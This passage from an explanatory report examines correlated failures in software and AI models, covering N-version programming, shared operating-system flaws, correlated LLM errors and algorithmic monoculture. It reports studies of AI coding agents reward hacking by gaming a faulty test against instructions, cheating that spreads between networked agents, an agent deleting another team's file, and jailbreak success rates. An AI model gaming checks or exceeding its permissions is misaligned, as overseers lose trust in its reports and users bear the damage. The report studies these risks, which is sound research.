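About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common education at one of them doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson also ruled out the specification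 as the cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of outside programming experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method never works.

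*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programmers who work independently can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Of all the programs that programmers might write, let θ(x) be the share that would fail on input x. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, and later researchers called it difficulty.

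The average of θ(x) over all inputs is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input. Now choose two programs separately. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)². Because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

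chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, but 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. Then the average failure rate, p, is 0.1%, and two programs with independent failures would fail together on one input per million. The actual rate is 100 per million, because every failure falls on the same 1% of inputs.

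Knight and Leveson's counts allow a rough estimate of these quantities. On average, a program failed about 702 times in a million, so p² is about 0.5 per million. The average pair failed together 13 times per million, so nearly all of its joint failures came from the variance. When one program failed, another chosen at random also failed 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% overall.

This seriously violates independence, but it leaves most of the benefit of diversity. The corresponding failure correlation, ρ, is only about 0.018, so the share of the 27 programs that fail on an input varies about as much as it would with 18 independent programs.

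That estimate is for random inputs, but an attacker looks for the most damaging input and needs only one shared failure, however rarely it occurs by chance. In 36 (22%) of the 162 possible pairs of a Virginia program and a California program, at least one of the million tests made both programs fail. These failures were wrong answers, only some of which would let an intruder in, so the 22% isn't an estimate of how often one attack works on two products. It does show why a low failure correlation in ordinary use is weak evidence of protection against deliberate attack.

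Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the shared faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce them. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low.

### How many flaws do operating systems share?

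Records of known vulnerabilities give more direct evidence about attacks. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, studied 11 server operating systems using the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the products they affect. For each pair of systems, they counted how many of the 2,270 usable entries from 1994 to 2011 applied to both.

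| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 | 444 | 17 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 |

Whether two operating systems have the same flaws depends more on how much code they share than on their names. Windows 2008 inherited much of its code from Windows 2003, and 84% of its recorded flaws also affected the older system. Debian and Red Hat come from different organizations, but both are versions of Linux, and 31% of Debian's flaws were also in Red Hat. Of the 560 flaws in Windows 2003, only two affected Red Hat. A region trying to keep one attack from reaching all its towns would gain much more by mixing Windows with Linux than by mixing two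 editions of Windows.

Removing unneeded programs also helped. When Garcia and colleagues counted flaws in everything that came with each system, 11 of the 55 pairs had none in common. That number rose to 21 when they left out flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker couldn't exploit over a network. With those exclusions, 130 flaws affected exactly two systems, 43 affected three, and seven affected more. The most widespread flaw affected six systems and was in the code for TCP, the protocol that manages connections on the Internet. Every system needs this code, and developers often copy it from one another.

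Past records were also a reasonable guide to which operating systems would share few flaws later. Using records up to 2009, Garcia and colleagues picked four that had rarely shared flaws: OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. In the next two years, only two new flaws affected more than one of them.

The database probably misses some shared flaws. The entry for a flaw in a remote login service listed four systems but left out Debian and Red Hat, even though it linked to notices from both. Garcia and colleagues also had to discard 293 entries, mostly because nobody had specified what the flaw was. About 60% of these involved Solaris or its open-source relative, so the figures for Solaris may be too low. But a flaw that two systems share may need a separate attack for each, so some shared entries overstate the danger.

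A database can't record flaws that nobody has reported, which attackers would most like to have. It also doesn't show how often attackers used each flaw. The products are now old, and the findings cover only operating systems. Two towns with unrelated operating systems may still run the same database, web server or remote access program. Garcia and colleagues cite a broader analysis by Rajnovic of 2,356 US government security notices from 2000 to 2010, in which 21% of the vulnerabilities affected more than one vendor.

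### Varying each copy automatically

Operators can get some diversity without buying different products. Automated diversity changes the internal arrangement of each copy of a program without changing what the program does.

Using different software works best against attacks that depend on where things are in a computer's memory. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 20-letter name but doesn't check the length of what it receives. An attacker can send a much longer name, and the excess overwrites whatever is next in memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program should run next. The attacker replaces that address with the address of code that gives them control. This attack, called a buffer overflow, requires the attacker to know the right address.

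Randomizing the memory layout puts code and data in different places in each copy of a program, or each time it starts. If there are 65,536 equally likely positions, a blind guess succeeds once in 65,536 tries. An attacker with one try at each of 100 towns would have about a 0.15% chance of getting into at least one, even though all 100 run the same product. This partly answers Charney's objection, because a computer can easily generate millions of variants.

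Garcia and colleagues describe two further approaches. Forrest and colleagues proposed varying programs during compilation, the step that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, and built a tool that changes the layout of one part of memory. Roeder and Schneider proposed periodically restarting each copy of a service from a newly varied version, so that what an attacker has learned about the old layout becomes outdated. They built a firewall and a storage service that work this way.

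A wrong guess at a memory address usually crashes the program. This keeps the attacker out, but a crash may be enough for one who only wants to stop the service. An attacker who can trick the program into revealing an address doesn't have to guess.

Automated diversity preserves a program's intended behavior, including any errors in its design. If a benefits system lets any employee approve their own claim, every randomized copy will too. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, difficult inputs remain equally difficult for every copy. A stolen password also works however memory is arranged, as does a weak one that an attacker guesses, which may have happened at Südwestfalen-IT. Protection against such attacks has to come from differences in passwords, access rules and the people who control them.

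Automated diversity weakens one argument for having many operators, because a central provider can randomize its copies of the software as easily as 100 towns can. A region can therefore make a memory attack fail on most of its machines without having separate administrators.

### Does AI-written code make separate programs more alike?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on this, partly because researchers have measured several kinds of similarity.

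Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, measured how similar the functions within each of 50 open-source projects were to one another in 2021, 2024 and 2026. Functions became less alike in the Java projects, with no significant change in the Python projects. But a project can become more varied internally while becoming more like other projects, so the study can't show whether two towns' programs would share flaws.

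In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared different people's entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle, where everyone in a contest tries to solve the same problem. He analyzed 61,565 entries to 285 contests. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the wording of the code grew more alike, but he found no such trend in contestants' overall approach. The clearest case of similar wording was the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of entries that set a seed used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel.

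Burtch suggests that people tell an AI tool which method to use and let it fill in the rest, so their solutions become alike only in the choices they leave to the tool. Contestants also have a strong incentive to find an approach that others have missed. A town commissioning a benefits system has no such incentive, and its staff may never mention how the program should check a web address or a file name. Security could therefore depend heavily on the details that become uniform.

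Studies have found the same flaws in code from different AI models. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office programs, using identical requests that did not mention security. Nine of the 17 types of vulnerability they found appeared in code from all three models. The study covered only nine programs. They had another AI tool review the code and told it to list at most five problems per program. It listed five every time, so it may have left out flaws that would have distinguished the three models.

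A larger test, *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (2026), examined 3,700 pieces of code from five openly available models. An AI judge found at least one security failure in 68.8% of them, and all five models had the same result on 65.5% of the requests. If each model had failed independently at the overall rate on every request, all five would have agreed about 16% of the time. This comparison is rough, but Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts such a gap when some requests are harder to fulfil safely than others. Requests involving databases or logins were especially likely to produce insecure code.

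Programs written by the same model may share flaws even when they do unrelated jobs. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that each model it tested had characteristic vulnerabilities that recurred across different kinds of application. An attacker who recognized which model had written a town's website could guess where to look for flaws. Models can also repeat bugs that people made before them. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), a study of earlier models completing code in places prone to errors, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to past human bugs.

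The most direct test, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment by giving the original missile specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs on their own. Combining five agents and 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 attempts, and 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In the main run of a million tests, 27 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

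That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the AI-written programs were more independent, because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Pairs of programs give a clearer comparison. Among pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, at least 108 of 158 shared a failure, compared with 36 of 90 for pairs from different universities in 1986. In 87 of the AI-written pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This suggests that AI-written programs share more of their mistakes, though only one problem was tested.

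Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they are nearly in a line. The same error appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents, because changing the language did not change which inputs were difficult.

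Eckhardt and Lee's formula also suggests how to choose programs that differ usefully. If two programs come from groups that use different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are difficult for both groups. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. A buyer who wants protection should therefore look for products that fail on different inputs, and can test for this directly, instead of assuming that a different supplier or language is enough.

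Combining the programs was still worthwhile. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting could not correct those 419 failures because each time at least two of the three programs had failed on the same input.

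## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Operators can use one AI model to check another's decisions. For example, a town might have one company's model assess benefit claims and another company's model review the results. The second model helps only if it is right in some cases that the first gets wrong. Likewise, 100 towns that each choose their own model can still fail together if the models make the same mistakes.

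*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one hosted by the company Hugging Face. For every pair of models, the study looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This leaves out agreement on right answers, which any two good models share.

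| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that each model picks at random among the wrong options. HELM questions have three wrong options, and most Hugging Face questions have nine. All pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict. But that baseline is easy to exceed because exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting. Two students who had never met would probably also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time.

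Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the effects of several factors on how often two models agreed. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where the designs are public. Models of similar size also agreed more. After accounting for these factors, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average still agreed more often than two average models, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM.

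A buyer can't always tell from the suppliers' names whether two models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of their shared errors.

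They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and later used the ratings to simulate hiring. Judged against human ratings, the more accurate models again made more similar errors. Having the same developer made no statistically clear difference.

### Measuring similarity in other ways

Counting matching answers ignores the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another gives A 49% and B 51%, they count as disagreeing even though their probabilities are nearly the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA that uses the probabilities. For each option, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign, then adds the results. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew an answer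 at random according to its own probabilities. The average of this sum over all questions is the observed agreement.

CAPA compares this with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Suppose that each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 70%. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and on one of the three wrong ones 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), for a total of 52%. The measure is then:

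CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 76%, CAPA is 0.24 ÷ 0.48, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using an architecture very different from the usual one did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

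AI judges also tend to favor models similar to themselves. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks them down where they are right and it is wrong.

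Models can also make similar errors when they forecast events instead of answering exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the earlier formula for the effective number of systems, three models with that average correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones. The models might have seen some outcomes during training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation barely changed.

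Some of this correlation would exist even if the models shared no flaws. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads are both off by 50 percentage points, in the same direction, on every toss. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro compares the models' figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared flaw.

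The combined forecast of Metaculus users was much more accurate than those of the models, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best model. People may therefore catch errors that another model would miss. However, before ChatGPT's release, people's errors varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors, possibly because the models learned from human writing. That comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

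These models are old by December 2026 standards. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, and both leaderboard studies date from 2025. If errors kept growing more alike as accuracy rose, current models would make more similar mistakes than the ones studied, but we can't tell from these data whether that happened.

### Are the models alike, or are some questions hard?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge how both leaderboard studies defined excess agreement. Garg also co-wrote the Kim paper. The argument is related to Eckhardt and Lee's result that difficult inputs make independently written programs fail together.

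Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If each had an 80% chance on every question, independently of the other, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so their results would match on 68% of questions. Now suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each has a 60% chance on every other question, again independently. Each is still 80% accurate, but the match rate rises to 76% solely because the questions vary in difficulty.

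To measure agreement, an analyst therefore needs a null model, which is a description of how the answers would look if the AI models were independent. Jo and colleagues built theirs from item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyze exams. It works as follows:

1. Treat each answer option as a separate item. An AI model gets an item right by choosing the correct option or by rejecting a wrong one. The 14,042 HELM questions become 56,168 items.
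2. Give each AI model j an ability, θⱼ. Give each item i an easiness, dᵢ, and a number aᵢ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a right result is Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%.
3. Find the values of θ, a and d that best fit all the recorded answers.
4. Subtract the predicted chance from each actual result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model with a 90% chance that gets the item wrong has a residual of −0.9.
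5. Correlate the residuals of each pair of AI models, after removing each model's average residual. A positive correlation means that the two agree more than their abilities and the difficulty of the items can explain.

When Jo and colleagues gave every item the same easiness, they found strong correlations, as the earlier studies had. When they let easiness vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated. A tempting wrong option counts as a hard item here, so the null model can also explain much of the agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, but decided it wasn't an important cause because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

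This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how the models did on it. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects simply look hard.

Jo and colleagues showed that similar models can look independent when they are compared only with each other. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess correlation almost vanished. As they added models from other companies, correlation appeared among the same OpenAI models, because the added models correctly answered some of the questions that had seemed hard. The same thing happened with 57 simple programs that predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Forty of these used the same method, called a random forest, and looked independent until the analysis included programs that used other methods.

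A flexible enough null model can account for any agreement between AI models. With two AI models, an analyst can sort the questions into four groups: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within each group, each model is either always right or always wrong, so no correlation remains. Jo and colleagues prove that a similar sorting works for any number of models and any pattern of answers. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement count as monoculture.

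Jo and colleagues can't tell from HELM's data whether its models are independent or all alike, because the models differ mainly in overall ability. They conclude that at least some monoculture exists on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models form two clusters that match contributors and model families better than strengths in particular subjects.

### Does the cause matter to an operator?

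Adding question difficulty to the null model changes the explanation for joint failures but doesn't prevent them. A town that pays the wrong benefit suffers the same loss whether its models share training data or the case was hard. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on the same question 8% of the time, twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. That is a failure correlation of 0.25, so any number of such models would count as at most four independent ones.

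The cause of a shared failure affects what the operator should do. If two models fail together because they learned from the same flawed source, a model with different training may get those cases right. If the claim form leaves out the information needed to decide, no model will help, and the town has to change the form. A clerk who knows the family, or a simple rule that rejects impossible dates, may easily settle a case that every current model gets wrong. For this reason, the Gradient Institute recommends adding human review and rule-based checks. It also recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign.

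A town can't learn from a leaderboard how often its models will fail together, because that depends on the mix of cases. If all the town's claims resembled the hard questions in the example, both models would be wrong on 16% of them. The town can avoid the dispute over null models by running candidate models on its own past cases and counting how often they are wrong on the same case.

For yes-or-no decisions, two wrong models always agree, so the 60% and 42% figures don't apply. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong. When there are many possible answers, such as the amount of a payment, two wrong models may still disagree, and staff can investigate the disagreement.

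### When someone attacks the models

For deliberate attacks, the useful measurement is the transfer rate, the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeed on another. It differs from the break rate, the share of all attempts that succeed on a single model.

AI models differ widely in how often people can get them to ignore their restrictions. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to do this. In the November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

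These rates limit how many attacks could transfer between the two models, but they don't determine how many would. If people had made exactly the same attempts on both, at most 2.6% of the attacks that worked on Nemotron could have worked on Terra, since 0.3 is 2.6% of 11.4. Anywhere from none to all of the attacks that worked on Terra could have worked on Nemotron. An attack developed against an easy target would therefore usually fail against a well-protected one, while an attack that gets through the best protection might work almost everywhere. The 2.6% is an illustration, not a measured transfer rate, because the contestants could adapt their attempts to each model.

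A low transfer rate also protects less if attackers can keep trying. At 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A town using the less common model would gain time and make the attack take more effort, but it would still need to notice and limit repeated attempts.

### Cheating that spreads between connected agents

Seeing one another's work can also cause models to fail together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with AI coding agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid forbade the agents to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to report a problem they could not solve as specified.

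Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In some teams, agents could open a shared record showing their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups ran on the same model.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label works like permission, and because even rejected code shows them how to pass the test. The label did matter, since a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

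Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbors, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where planted honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds where they posted warnings that the test was faulty. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

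Warnings worked best when they came early. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% cheated even after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. In a team with one unlabeled cheat, one warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments, including all those with networks, used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other models reacted differently to the same situation. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that cheating might stop at some models in a mixed network, but Vaid didn't test mixed networks. Claude models may not always resist, either. Vaid cites another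 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The experiments mean that testing each town's agent alone can miss something that makes the agents fail together. If 100 towns' agents learn from a shared library of accepted solutions, one bad solution can reach all of them, even though each town controls its own agent. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

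### What does variety cost?

Using several models usually means some operators don't get the best one. Gray Swan also tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

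| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an operator has to check each model, not just its developer. The rates also depend on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran earlier models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, a much smaller gap.

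The earlier example of 100 towns can be used to calculate when adding a worse AI model reduces expected harm. Suppose that each model's cheating rate is its yearly chance of failing in every town that uses it, that different models fail independently, and that harm grows with the square of the number of towns down. If all 100 towns use GPT-6.2 Astra, the expected harm is 0.008 × 10,000, or 80. If half of them switch to Claude Fable 5.2, it rises to 124. An even split reduces expected harm only if the second model's failure rate is below 2.4%, about three times Astra's.

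Expected harm can still fall if a smaller share of towns uses the worse model. If 84 towns use Astra and 16 use Fable, it falls to 68, although the average number of towns down each year rises from 0.8 to 1.3. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, switching even one town doesn't reduce expected harm. These numbers only illustrate the tradeoff, because real cheating rates are not yearly chances of a joint failure.

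### Training models that rarely fail together

Developers could reduce this problem by training several accurate models that rarely err on the same case. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove when this is possible with a single set of training data. They consider k models that learn to answer a yes-or-no question, and count a joint error when all k get the same case wrong.

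If a program trained on one random set of data has a chance q of getting a particular case wrong, then k programs trained on independent sets all get it wrong with probability qᵏ. When q is 5%, three such programs have a one in 8,000 chance of all getting the case wrong, compared with 5% for three copies of the same program.

Whether models trained on the same data make different mistakes depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that one in 1,000 residents belongs to a group whose claims need different treatment, and that the training data contain 1,000 randomly chosen residents. The chance that the data include nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Every program trained on those data may then reject the group's valid claims, however many programs there are, because no training method can make up for the missing information. To reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, the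 developer needs data on about 4,600 residents. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases the amount of data has to grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance of a joint error.

Other errors come from random choices that the learning program makes during training, such as its starting values. Training again on the same data with new random choices can then correct an error. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods that are replicable, meaning that if the random choices stay fixed, the method usually gives the same answer about a case even when it learns from a fresh set of data. Let ρ here be the chance that the two answers differ, which is unrelated to failure correlation. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible training sets:

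chance that all k programs are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

For q = 5%, ρ = 1% and k = 3, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%. That is worse than using three separate sets of data but much better than using three copies. The method produces programs that differ even though its answers are so stable, because the stability means that errors depend mostly on the random choices and little on the data. Making those choices again therefore gives a nearly independent chance of being right.

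Replicable methods need a lot of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or more. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data between programs when a developer needs only a few programs. If halving the data doubles the chance of an error on a particular case from 2% to 4%, two programs trained on separate halves would both get that case wrong only 0.16% of the time, compared with 2% for two copies of a program trained on everything. Averaged over all cases, the proven advantage is much smaller, a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The proof also assumes that some rule available to the program gets every case right.

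The proofs don't directly cover a town that adapts an existing foundation model, because the developer has already chosen most of the training data. If 100 towns adapt the same model using separate local records, those records may correct different errors, but the adapted models still share any gap in the original data that the local records don't fill.

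## What happens when many institutions decide with the same model?

A group of institutions can get worse results after they all switch to a more accurate model, even if nothing breaks and nobody attacks the model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for employers who compete for the same candidates. In their setup, two firms each hire one person. Both want the same qualities but can't observe them directly, so each needs a ranking of the candidates. A firm can use its own reviewers' ranking or one from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

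### Why a better algorithm can mean worse hiring

Suppose one of three candidates is a star. A firm gains 1 from hiring the star and nothing from hiring either of the others. Each firm's own reviewers rank the star first 70% of the time, the algorithm does so 85% of the time, and both rank the star last otherwise. All of these rankings are independent.

If both firms use their own reviewers, the firm that hires first gets the star 70% of the time. When it misses the star, the second firm still has a 70% chance of hiring them, so one of the firms hires the star 91% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7). If both use the algorithm, the second firm can't make up for the first firm's mistake, because its list also has the star at the bottom. One of them hires the star only 85% of the time.

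Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the star, averaged over which firm hires first.

| | Other firm uses its reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its reviewers | 45.5% | 40.25% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 55.25% | 42.5% |

Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the star, although each would have had 45.5% if both had kept their reviewers. Together they would do best if only one used the algorithm, which gives a 95.5% chance that one of them hires the star. But the firm with reviewers could then improve its own chance by switching to the algorithm.

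In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 82.4% and 91%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own reviewers. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that the firms gain from using it despite sharing its mistakes.

The general theorem requires that accuracy can vary smoothly, that a ranking approaches the true order as accuracy rises, and that a more accurate ranking gives a better first choice even after some candidates have gone. It also needs two less obvious conditions:

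- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on the same list. This makes a fresh opinion worth having after a rival has hired.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since that firm is more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

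If these conditions hold, however accurate the reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though the two firms together would hire better people without it.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones of equal accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better using the same algorithm as its rival than using an equally accurate one of its own.

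The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were small. In one example with three candidates, the two firms' total gain was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, the average gain per firm fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing freely get at least half of the best possible total, regardless of the number of firms and sources of advice. Their proof assumes that no hire has a negative value and that rankings tend to put any two candidates in the right order. Kleinberg and Raghavan did not make the first assumption, so they could construct cases in which a total gain became a loss.

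A central body could avoid the problem by combining separate judgments into one list. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated this with 1,000 candidates. A shared list that averaged every firm's independent scores led to the best hires. Separate lists did almost as well, and a shared list based on a single score did worst. But producing the separate scores still costs money, and the advantage shrinks if reviewers at different firms have the same prejudices.

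### Being rejected everywhere

An employer that misses a good candidate can hire someone else, but a candidate whom every employer rejects has no job. Systemic exclusion means that every institution a person turns to rejects them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use "outcome homogenization" for the tendency of the same people to get bad results from every decision-maker. They measure it as follows:

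homogenization = observed share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if failures were independent

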